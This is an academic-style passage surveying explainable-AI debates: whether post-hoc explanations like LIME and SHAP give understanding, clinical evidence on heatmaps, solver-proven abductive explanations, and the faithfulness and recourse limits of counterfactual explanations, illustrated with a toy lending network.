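3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not give a significant degree of understanding.
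4. Therefore post-hoc explanations do not give a significant degree of understanding.

As Fleisher discusses it, the first premise is about whether the explanation and the model compute their answers in the same way, while the second is about whether their outputs agree. LIME adds up a few weighted features, whereas a neural network passes its input through many layers of nonlinear steps. The two premises would be nearly identical if "different" had its mathematical sense, in which two functions are different only if their outputs differ somewhere.

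Fleisher accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. The second claim is not true of every explanation, since the two-out-of-three rule matches the small lender's network exactly, but accepting it only makes Fleisher's task harder.

On Fleisher's account, people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation of it and can use its information about causal patterns. A causal pattern is a regularity, possibly with exceptions, in how one thing changes when someone changes another. Understanding comes in degrees, so students can gain some from Newton's mechanics even though it is only approximately true.

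### The ideal gas law and LIME

Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law,

$$PV=nRT,$$

which relates a gas's pressure $P$, volume $V$, temperature $T$ and amount $n$, with $R$ a constant. The model behind it treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. No such molecules exist, but the law works well for thin gases. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, it gives a pressure of 0.998 bar. The van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size and attraction of the molecules, gives 0.994. If someone squeezes the same gas into a quarter of a litre, the law gives 100 bar and the corrected equation only 62.

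The gas law has both faults raised in the rationalization objection. It misdescribes how pressure arises, and its predictions are sometimes badly wrong. Yet people who learn it understand gases better than before, so it is a counterexample to the general idea behind the third premise.

Fleisher then argues that LIME's falsehoods have the same benefits as those in scientific models. One is simplicity, since people can work through a short linear equation by hand. Another is that an idealization can show which factors matter little. The gas law sets attraction between molecules to zero, and LIME gives zero weight to some features or greys out parts of a photograph. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier had sorted pictures into wolves and huskies. LIME greyed out the animals and left the snow, which the classifier was using to recognize wolves.

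Finally, idealizations can isolate one causal pattern among many. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that have not. Biologists explain this with a model in which sharing benefits a bat because other bats return the favour. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution, but leaving them out makes the effect of returned favours easier to see. LIME also ignores real influences by considering only inputs close to the applicant's. Fleisher thinks this suits applicants, who can more easily make a small change to their income than a huge change to their debts.

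Simplicity is weak evidence on its own, as Fleisher admits, because anyone can invent a simple model that is completely wrong. The other two benefits depend on whether the features LIME drops matter little near the applicant, and whether the pattern it isolates exists in the black box. The comparison with science doesn't settle either question.

### Distortions that matter

The philosopher Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the gas law with an idealization that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the cut-off.

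Suppose a road and a farm each emit ten tonnes of nitrogen, and half of each source's nitrogen lands more than 5 km away. Because the model ignores road nitrogen that lands beyond 5 km, it would count five tonnes from the road and ten from the farm, so the farm would appear responsible for two thirds of the pollution instead of half. The same cut-off might do no harm in a study of the air beside a motorway. An explanation that lists only a model's top five features could similarly mislead someone looking for discrimination, because race might come sixth.

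Sullivan borrows a standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, under which an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. Physicists can show that the gas law meets this standard for thin gases. They write the corrections as a series,

$$\frac{PV}{nRT}=1+B\,\frac{n}{V}+C\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2+\cdots,$$

where $B$ and $C$ depend on how the molecules interact. As the gas gets thinner, $n/V$ approaches zero and the corrections disappear.

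Sullivan proposes three tests for applying the standard to explanations. The small lender's applicant from the earlier example has a stable income, low debt and a short credit history. LIME, limited to two features, gives the explanation "approve if income is stable and debt is low".

| Test | What it requires | Result for this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Map | It matches the black box on every input | Fails, with 6 of 8 |
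| Elimination | Removing the features it treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged | Passes, since the network approves this applicant with either credit history |
| Probability | One of the other tests holds with at least a chosen probability | Passes the map test at 70% but not at 80% |

If the user allowed only one feature, LIME's explanation might include only income. It would fail the elimination test, because the network would refuse the same applicant if their debt were high.

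Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealizations of this kind, but the evidence is limited. In one comparison, even the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. This result fails the map test, but the gas law would fail it too, since it is wrong at high pressure. Sullivan also cites models that researchers built to fool LIME and SHAP, but these are weak evidence of how often explanations of ordinary models fail. Sullivan knew of no experiment that used the elimination test, although the erasure tests that keep only the important features are similar to it.

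The standard also rules out the bat model, which deliberately leaves out things that make a difference. LIME could therefore fail Sullivan's tests and still resemble a respectable scientific model, but people would then need some other reason to trust it. Sullivan suggests combining several imperfect explanations, as chemists do with incompatible models of chemical bonds. For example, an attack designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP. But someone must decide how to weigh explanations that disagree, and Sullivan doubts that combining them would help anyone except engineers who audit models.

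Counterfactual explanations raise a different problem. Their defenders point out that they can't be false because they come from the black box itself, but Sullivan replies that someone still has to choose which of the many possible changes to report. Software that looks for changes a loan applicant can make might recommend paying off a debt, even if the applicant's sex had more influence on the refusal. This may be good advice, but it misleads the applicant about why the lender refused. It can also be bad advice if the software ignores how one change affects another, for example if paying off the debt uses up the applicant's savings. Sullivan therefore wants users to know whether they are getting advice or an explanation.

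### Whether users know the limits

People who use the gas law usually know when it will fail, but applicants rarely know when a list of important features will. Sullivan regards this lack of knowledge as a separate way for an idealization to fail, even if the mathematics is sound.

Fleisher replies that scientists often have no independent access to what they study either. They judge models of bat evolution or the climate by the models' predictive accuracy and other signs of quality, and people can judge explanation models the same way. Fleisher concedes that successful uses of post-hoc explanation may be rare now and claims only that nothing in principle prevents them.

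Explaining a black box is easier than explaining nature in one respect, because the black box's owner can test an explanation on any input. Oh makes a similar point when comparing black boxes with human experts, whose minds nobody can inspect as systematically. But such tests help users only if the owner tells them the results.

There is some evidence that users overestimate what they have learned. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of output from explanation methods and often thought they understood more than they did. Babic, Gerke and colleagues call this ersatz understanding. The explanations may still have given the ophthalmologists some real understanding, but the finding means that asking people whether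 they understand is a poor way to find out.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Scientists often use a model only as a means of understanding a disease or a material. Oh defends using post-hoc explanations for this purpose.

Oh's example is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognize type 2 diabetes from pancreatic tissue. Researchers had usually focused on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the explanations indicated that the best model relied more on two other types of cell and on nerve structures. The explanations also led the team to measure directly the distance between fat cells and the islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, the team found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

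The evidence for this finding is the measurement. The fat cells would have been closer even if the explanation had misrepresented the model. The explanation suggested where to look, a use that Babic, Gerke and colleagues explicitly accept. They agree that researchers may generate hypotheses from many different approximations of a black box, so the two sides hardly disagree on this point. But the study gives little support to the claim that explanations help people understand the model itself. Oh acknowledges relying on a single case study and not defining measurable limits for an acceptable approximation.

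Oh also replies to Rudin that an interpretable model is itself only an approximation of the world, so people who accept one should also accept an approximation of a black box. Oh overlooks the difference between predicting an outcome and making a decision. If a lender uses a points scorecard, the scorecard may be wrong about who will repay a loan, but it is an accurate description of how the lender decides, whereas a post-hoc explanation of a black box may be wrong about both who will repay and how the lender decides.

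### Evidence from medicine

Hatherley and colleagues argue in the *Hastings Center Report* that post-hoc explanations can help clinicians predict how a model will behave, make clinicians and models more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. To support the first claim, they cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed. This ability is close to what Fleisher means by understanding.

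Their main evidence for the second comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. All the radiologists saw a score from an AI model, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the regions most relevant to the score. In a parallel experiment, workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on images with and without a lesion or defect.

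| | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Followed the model when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Overruled the model when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |

Hatherley and colleagues quote Senoner and colleagues as saying that experts who saw explanations of a model's predictions were "more likely to overrule them when they were wrong". That was true of the factory workers, but radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the model's errors than those without. This difference is weak evidence either way, because the model's accuracy figures imply that it misread only five of the 50 X-rays.

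The radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because it was right on 45 of the 50 images, this alone would improve their results. They detected the same share of lesions as the other group, 90.4%, and their whole gain came from raising false alarms on fewer of the healthy X-rays, about 23% instead of 32%. The model's own balanced accuracy was 82.2%, only 1.6 points lower than that of the radiologists with heatmaps. Anything that made them trust the model more might have had the same effect, so the experiment isn't good evidence that they understood it better.

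The factory result is more convincing, but the heatmaps there marked where a circuit board differed from a faultless one. Knowing where to look for a defect is useful even to someone who learns nothing about how the model calculated its score.

Other clinical results are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with a model's predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations, though 20 of them did worse. Of the 34 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that measured effects on decisions, 23 reported improvements, but only eight of the review's 51 studies had a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, a model's predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In another, 45 emergency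 physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw predictions with heatmaps during real work. Explanations that showed similar cases or counterfactuals had better results, although the most rigorous study of these used non-experts.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that critics hold explanation models to a higher standard than human experts, who are often biased and can't report exactly how they reached a judgment. This is a fair objection to demanding perfect faithfulness. But whether a particular explanation helps a doctor still has to be tested in experiments, and so far the evidence that heatmaps help is weak.

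### When someone is owed the true reason

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has a stable income, high debt and a short credit history. The broker's rule, "approve if income is stable", is useless to this applicant, who wants to know why the lender refused them and may have a moral or legal claim to an answer. Fleisher accepts that such an answer must be true. If the lender blames a low income but decided on other grounds, it has not respected the applicant's right to an explanation. The defence of useful falsehoods therefore doesn't extend to the reason a lender gives for a refusal.

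Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people are owed a justification rather than an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeals judge, for example, examines whether the reasons in a ruling are sound, and usually does not ask what really moved the trial judge. Suppose an algorithm places a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. LIME would not reveal what drove the algorithm, and a list of feature weights would not morally justify the decision. They argue that Tom is owed a justification that refers to considerations such as medical need and the chance of a successful transplant.

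A decision can have a good justification that played no part in it. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a proposal because it threatens the manager's own role, but blames the budget. A lack of money might be a good reason to say no. But if an employee finds the money, the manager will still reject the proposal, because the decision never depended on the budget.

The real reason for a decision also matters for fairness, as one of Babic, Cohen and Savulescu's own examples shows. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that disadvantages drivers of red sports cars. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't always lead people to trust it. But if the algorithm were secret and Tom drove a red sports car, a hospital could still find respectable medical grounds for his low place in the queue, and nobody would discover the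 penalty. Tom would need to know which factors the algorithm used to tell whether his place was fair. Babic, Gerke and colleagues similarly recommend an interpretable model for allocating scarce dialysis machines, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

An idealized explanation can still help someone find the true reason. For the refused applicant, LIME's two-feature explanation gives high debt and a short credit history as the reasons. The lender can test this by running the network again with an unstable income instead of a stable one. The result is still a refusal, so the high debt and short history are enough to guarantee one. The lender can then tell the applicant this, which is exactly true of the network, without mentioning the linear model.

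## Abductive explanations with logical guarantees

The lender gives an abductive explanation when it tells a refused applicant that high debt and a short credit history together guarantee a refusal. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) showed how software can find and prove such statements about any model that researchers can write as a set of logical constraints, including neural networks. These explanations are post hoc but proven, which makes them the most direct challenge to the claim that explanations must be wrong.

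### Weak, minimal and minimum-size explanations

Let $f$ be the model and $x$ the applicant's feature values. A set of features $S$ is a weak abductive explanation if every possible input $z$ that has the applicant's values for the features in $S$ gets the same prediction:

$$\forall z:\quad \bigl(z_i=x_i \text{ for every } i\in S\bigr)\ \Rightarrow\ f(z)=f(x).$$

The set of all features always passes this test, but it only repeats the prediction. A minimal explanation passes the test but fails if any feature is dropped. A minimum-size explanation has the fewest features of any explanation that passes.

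A minimal explanation is not always the smallest one. Suppose a lender approves anyone who owns a home, and also anyone with a stable income and low debt. For an applicant with all three, "owns a home" and "stable income and low debt" are both minimal explanations, but only the first is the smallest.

Checking that an explanation is minimal only requires trying to drop each feature separately. Marques-Silva (2022) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that adding a feature to a set that guarantees the prediction can't undo the guarantee. So if removing one feature breaks the guarantee, removing others along with it can't restore it.

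### The deletion algorithm

The standard algorithm starts with every feature fixed at the applicant's value and then goes through the features one by one:

1. Free the next feature, so that it can take any value, along with any features already free.
2. Ask a solver whether the model could now give a different prediction.
3. If it could, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation. If it couldn't, leave the feature free.

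A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. Here the constraints describe the model, the fixed features and a prediction different from the one the applicant received.

The small lender's network approves anyone with at least two "yes" answers, so it approves the applicant with a stable income, low debt and a short credit history ($I=1$, $D=1$, $L=0$).

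| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Could the network refuse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income | low debt, short history | Yes, if income is unstable | Keep |
| Low debt | stable income, short history | Yes, if debt is high | Keep |
| Long history | stable income, low debt | No | Leave free |

The explanation is therefore "stable income and low debt".

For an applicant with three "yes" answers, the explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm frees the features. If it frees income first, the network still approves, because low debt and a long history are enough together. Neither is enough alone, so the explanation is "low debt and long history". Starting with debt gives "stable income and long history", and starting with history gives "stable income and low debt". All three explanations are correct and equally short.

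### Which inputs count as possible

The guarantee covers every possible input, so it depends on which inputs count as possible. Suppose a stable income and a long credit history always go together. Then a stable income alone guarantees approval for the applicant with three "yes" answers, because anyone with a stable income also has a long history. A long history alone would also guarantee approval, but low debt alone would not. The explanation that uses only stable income would be false if someone with a stable income, high debt and a short history applied.

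*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) describes software that learns such rules from data. In its example from census records, everyone listed as a husband or wife is married, so an explanation that already contains "husband" can drop "married". The rules have no exceptions in the training data but may have some elsewhere, so the software lists the rules behind each explanation for people to check.

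Excluding impossible inputs also means that a minimal explanation can include features the model doesn't use. This can't happen if every input counts as possible, since letting an unused feature vary can't change the prediction. In the earlier example, where home ownership and a stable income always went together, "owns a home and has low debt" would be a valid minimal explanation of an approval, although the network doesn't use home ownership.

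### The pit viper and the toad

A solver can also check explanations from other methods by searching for an input that fits the explanation but gets a different prediction. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for LIME and for Anchor, a later method by LIME's creators that looks for anchor rules.

Their first example is a toy model that sorts animals into seven classes. Each class gets a score from a tiny decision tree that tests one feature, and the highest score wins. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor's explanation was that the animal has no hair, gives no milk, has no fins and meets a condition about its teeth, although the model doesn't use hair or teeth. A toad meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

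The researchers then trained larger models, with 50 trees per class, on five datasets and checked an explanation for every distinct record. An explanation failed if the solver found a counterexample. The table also compares the average number of features in Anchor's explanations and in minimal abductive explanations.

| Data | Anchor failed | LIME failed | Features, Anchor | Features, abductive |
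|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (census) | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 of 12 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 of 9 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 of 15 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 of 11 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 of 21 | 9.0 |

Most of Anchor's explanations were too short to guarantee the prediction. Anchor did well on the lending data, where one or two features usually determine the prediction.

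This is a harsh test for LIME, whose top features are not meant to guarantee anything. It is fairer to Anchor, because the definition of an anchor, quoted in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), says that changes to the other features "do not matter". But the software is only designed to reach a chosen success rate, which was about 95% in most experiments with its forerunner in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). A rule can reach that rate and still fail the audit because of a single unusual combination of features.

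Later checks had mixed results. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* reports similar results for LIME and SHAP when researchers treat their explanations as lists of sufficient features. Yu and colleagues found that the measured correctness of LIME, SHAP and Anchor could rise significantly once they ruled out impossible inputs. Some of the 2019 failures therefore probably involved people who could not exist, although the toad example involved a real animal.

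### Why proofs are expensive

The deletion algorithm calls the solver only once per feature, but each call can involve a very hard problem. In a typical neural network, each neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A solver represents this as an on/off switch, so 100 neurons have $2^{100}$ combinations of switch settings. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but no known method is fast for every network.

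Finding a minimum-size explanation takes more work. The algorithm Ignatiev and colleagues use repeatedly tests the smallest set of features that earlier failures haven't ruled out. For the applicant with a stable income, low debt and a short history, it starts with no features fixed. The solver might find that the network refuses someone with an unstable income, high debt and a short history, so the explanation must include income or debt. The algorithm tries income alone, and the solver finds a refusal with high debt. It tries debt alone, and the solver finds a refusal with an unstable income. It then tries income and debt together, which succeeds.

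The number of proposals can grow exponentially with the number of features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) report in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, meaning no known algorithm is fast in all cases, and harder still for neural networks. On the German credit data in the 2019 audit, repairing an explanation took 8 seconds on average, while finding a smallest one took 63 seconds and reduced the average length from 9.0 features to 6.3.

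Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use interval arithmetic to avoid many of the difficult solver calls. Suppose that, with one feature free, the predicted class's score must lie between 1.1 and 1.7 and its rival's between 0.4 and 1.0. The prediction can't change, so the feature can stay free without a call to the solver. If the intervals overlap, the solver is still needed. For a network with six layers of eight neurons that reads handwritten digits, this reduced the time per image from about 7.6 minutes to 2.1, but for some smaller networks it was slower. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, split the range of a feature into pieces and simplify the network separately for each. This saved around 40% of the time on some datasets, again mainly for deeper networks.

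The standard definition has another weakness when features are continuous, because it fixes their exact values. A guarantee for someone who earns $41,237 needn't cover someone who earns a dollar more. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, allow any condition on the features, such as "debt is less than half of income", as long as every input that meets it gets the same prediction. They speed up the search by fixing some neurons in the on or off state that the original input produces. Their method works on deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle, but they acknowledge that the explanations "remain large and complex", and people need pictures or other aids to read them.

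### Guarantees for small changes

For images, researchers often weaken the guarantee so that it applies only when each free pixel changes by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. Without this limit, the free pixels could take any colour, which could turn a picture of a 7 into a 9.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use this definition and free many pixels at once. It isn't safe to free two pixels just because each passes the test on its own. The small lender's network approves an applicant with three "yes" answers whichever single feature varies, but not if two vary together. FAME therefore calculates the most that changing each pixel $j$ could help each rival class $i$, written $c_{ij}$, and frees a group of pixels $A$ only if

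$$\sum_{j\in A} c_{ij}\le m_i\quad\text{for every rival class } i,$$

where $m_i$ is a cautious estimate of the predicted class's lead over class $i$ on the original image. After freeing a group, FAME recalculates these limits for the remaining pixels and tries again. The limits are cautious, so the guarantee is sound, but the explanation may contain pixels it doesn't need.

The table compares FAME with VERIX+, which uses an exact solver and was the best earlier method according to Boumazouza and colleagues. It gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and the time to find it. Each digit image has 784 pixels.

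| Network | Pixels, VERIX+ | Pixels, FAME | Seconds, VERIX+ | Seconds, FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 225 | 13.9 | 8.8 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 122 | 56.7 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 333 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 322 | 185.0 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster every time and gave shorter explanations for three of the four networks. These networks are tiny, and the fully connected one for digits has only two hidden layers of ten neurons and about 8,000 weights.

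Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional layers that recognizes everyday objects in images of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's search took about 32 minutes per image, and its final explanations left an average of 241 pixels free, so they still contained more than three quarters of the image. (The paper gives a higher average, 476 free pixels, for an earlier stage. The last stage can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different images.)

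Even a short explanation of this kind reveals little about why the network classified the image as a 7. It identifies the pixels that must stay fixed to protect the prediction against small changes, which is useful for safety testing. When no small change to an image could alter its prediction, the minimal explanation contains no pixels. The averages in the table leave out such images.

### Explanations that are usually sufficient

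Another way to shorten explanations is to accept a high probability instead of a guarantee. A set $S$ then counts as an explanation if

$$\Pr_z\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\mid z_i=x_i \text{ for every } i\in S\bigr]\ge\delta$$

for a chosen $\delta$, such as 95%. The answer depends on how common each input is.

In the earlier SHAP calculation, with all eight rows of the lender's table equally likely, the applicant's stable income raised the chance of approval from 50% to 75%. Fixing the short history as well lowers it back to 50%. Adding a feature can therefore make an explanation worse, and checking that no single feature can be removed no longer proves that an explanation is minimal. Bassan and colleagues note that finding a truly minimal explanation of this kind is NP-hard even for a decision tree, although the version with a full guarantee is easy to compute for trees. In *On Computing Probabilistic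 Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) settle for sets from which no single feature can be removed. They can find these sets quickly for decision trees, and in their experiments the sets were usually truly minimal.

The problem is easier when one set of features has to work on average across all inputs. In the lender's case, the average chance that two applicants who match on the chosen features get the same decision rises from 50% with no features to 62.5% with income, 75% with income and history, and 100% with all three. Bassan and colleagues proved that adding a feature never lowers this average, and that for a fixed dataset, software can find a minimal set quickly even for a neural network. But such a set only shows which features matter overall, so it won't help an applicant who wants to know about one decision.

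At a threshold of 75%, "stable income" is an acceptable explanation of the approval, so the explanation is again the broker's rule, with its exceptions. Rudin's objection to explanations that are right 90% of the time also applies here, unless people know which applicants are the exceptions.

### Do they refute Rudin's argument?

Abductive explanations refute the claim that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong, because a solver can prove a guarantee even about a network that nobody can follow. Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Kolárik and colleagues note that reasoning about rounded arithmetic is much harder. Rounding could matter when two classes are almost tied, but it is a far smaller problem than the errors Rudin had in mind.

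The narrower claim, about explanation models that give an output for every input, still holds. If all features are yes/no, an abductive explanation with two features covers a quarter of the possible inputs, and one with nine covers one in 512. A collection of explanations could cover every input. For the small lender, the three pairs of "yes" answers describe every approval, and together they are equivalent to the two-out-of-three rule. For a complicated model, the collection would usually be too long to read.

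These explanations also don't describe how a model computes its answer. In the 2019 audit, one correct explanation for classifying the pit viper as a reptile is that it has a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs. The explanation omits venom, even though the toy model's score for "reptile" depends only on whether the animal is venomous. It can do so because, with those six features fixed, every other class scores so low that "reptile" wins even if the animal isn't venomous. Another explanation of the same length includes venom and leaves out the tail. Both are true, but a reader couldn't learn from either that venom is what raises the reptile score.

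Choosing between valid explanations can also hide an important reason for a decision. Suppose a lender's model refuses all immigrants, as well as anyone with high debt and a short credit history. For an immigrant with both, "high debt and short credit history" is a correct minimal explanation, and the lender could give it without mentioning immigration. An auditor should therefore ask for all the minimal explanations, or at least whether immigration appears in any of them. Marques-Silva describes research on both questions.

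Such an audit needs a formula for the model, whereas LIME and Anchor need only its outputs. Applicants usually have to trust the lender or a regulator, but a single counterexample can disprove a false guarantee. For example, if the lender says that a stable income and low debt guarantee approval, one refused applicant with both shows that the claim is false.

Like Rudin, Izza and colleagues distrust the popular methods, and they say that explanations like LIME's should not be used in high-risk decisions. But they disagree with Rudin about the remedy. They think that interpretable models are not always an option, and that even decision trees need formal explanations because their paths can contain redundant conditions. For a model of the size used in the 2019 audit, with a few hundred small trees at most and about 20 features, a lender can already get a proven reason for each refusal within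 seconds.

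## Whether counterfactual explanations are faithful

To prove an abductive explanation, a lender needs a formula for its model and a solver. Checking a counterfactual explanation requires much less, because anyone who can run the model can change the input and look at the new decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that companies use such explanations to account for automated decisions without disclosing their models. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan at an income of £45,000.

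By their definition, a counterfactual explanation names some features and gives other values for them that would have led to a different score if every other feature had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a desired score $y'$, their software looks for the changed input

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

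The first term penalizes changed inputs whose score is far from the desired one, and the software raises its weight $\lambda$ until the score is close enough. The second term is the distance between the two inputs:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ measures how much people differ on feature $k$, as the median distance of their values from the median value. This choice of distance tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. It fails for a yes/no feature on which more than half of the people agree, because the median distance is then zero, so someone has to choose a scale by hand.

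### One run of the model

The small lender's network refuses an applicant who has a stable income, high debt and a short credit history. It would have approved the same applicant if either the debt had been low or the credit history had been long, so two counterfactual explanations are true.

Each statement describes one row of the lender's table, and the lender can confirm it by running the network once. The statements don't rely on a second model or an approximation, so Rudin's argument that an explanation must disagree with the black box somewhere doesn't apply. But they leave out too much for the applicant to work out the two-out-of-three rule, since 32 of the 256 ways the network might behave fit the refusal and both counterfactuals.

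A single run can't confirm that a change is the smallest one that works. The search by Wachter and colleagues can get stuck on a change that is smaller than similar ones but not the smallest overall, so they start it from several random points and keep the best result. The lender's statement about £45,000 could be true even if £38,000 would have been enough. Ruling out a smaller change takes an exhaustive search or a proof. When a language model writes a counterfactual about its own answer, even the counterfactual itself may be false, and checking it requires running the model on the changed input.

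### What the applicant infers

An applicant who hears "with low debt, we would have approved you" will probably take it to mean more than that.

| Claim | Is it true for the small lender? |
|---|---|
| With low debt, the network would have approved this applicant | Yes |
| High debt was the reason for the refusal | Only in part, since a long credit history would also have changed the decision |
| If the applicant pays off the debt, the lender will approve them | Only if their income stays stable and the lender keeps the same network |
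| Low debt would help other refused applicants in the same way | For two of the three refused rows with high debt |

The exception in the last row is the applicant with three "no" answers, whom the network would still refuse with low debt. If a model may be arbitrarily complex, nothing guarantees this kind of inference, by the theorem on ordinary counterfactuals in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

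There is little evidence on what people learn from counterfactual explanations, and the medical studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed don't show what someone refused a loan would conclude from one.

### Choosing among true counterfactuals

In an appendix, Rudin objects that a decision usually has several counterfactual explanations and that a lender doesn't know which one is useful to the applicant. She doesn't claim there that they are false. An applicant might qualify by cutting their debt by $5,000 and raising their savings by 50%, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender should tell the applicant about the easier option, but it would have to ask which one that is, and the applicant may discover only later that a better-paid job is harder to get than they thought.

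Software that generates counterfactual explanations usually ranks the possible changes by a distance calculated from the training data, which has little to do with the effort each change would take. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine that a year in the same job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either one more year in the job or $8,000 more income. The first lender's software would recommend waiting a year and the second's would recommend earning more, even if both lenders used the same model.

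Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. They also mention an earlier proposal by Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale to let consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit history and see the effect. This answers Rudin's objection well, since applicants could then look for the route that suits them. It is less attractive to lenders because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, enough counterfactuals would eventually reveal the model, and companies like counterfactual explanations partly because they keep the model secret.

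As with abductive explanations, the choice of counterfactual can hide an important reason for the decision. Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least 50 points. An applicant has 48, having lost 20 points for a past bankruptcy and three for debt. The nearest counterfactual might be slightly lower debt, although the bankruptcy took away far more points. Official guidance on the notices that US lenders must send includes a method that compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified. That method would probably put the bankruptcy first. Barocas and colleagues warn that because counterfactuals tend to involve features that are easy to change, they could conceal that a decision depended largely on race.

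Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then asked what changes would bring five students' predictions to the average. For the two black students, the changes were a higher exam score and being white. For the three white students, only the exam score changed. All five explanations are true of the same network, but someone who read only the three about white students would not learn that it used race.

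Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual can provide evidence that a protected attribute affected a decision, but that the attribute's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that it had no effect. Sullivan also objects to this selectivity and finds that counterfactual methods often fail as idealizations. The direct test of whether race mattered is to change race alone, as with the imaginary recidivism model.

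### Turning a changed feature into an action

Advice on how to get a different decision is called recourse. A counterfactual is often poor recourse because people can't change one feature of their lives and hold all the others fixed. The small lender's applicant might leave a steady job for better-paid but irregular work to pay off their debt. They would then have low debt, an unstable income and a short history, and the network would refuse them again.

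Barocas and colleagues illustrate the same problem with income and time in a job. Suppose, for example, that a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to five times their years in the job, and approves scores of 60 or more. Someone who earns $40,000 and has been in their job for three years scores 55. The lender can truthfully tell them that $5,000 more income would have been enough. But if they move to a new job that pays $50,000, their score falls to 50. If they stay where they are for another year, they qualify without a raise. The lender's explanation doesn't mention time in the job, so the applicant has no reason to think that leaving would lower their score.

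Going too far in the recommended direction can also be a mistake. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have stayed five or more. An applicant might hear that three years would be enough, reapply after five and fail.

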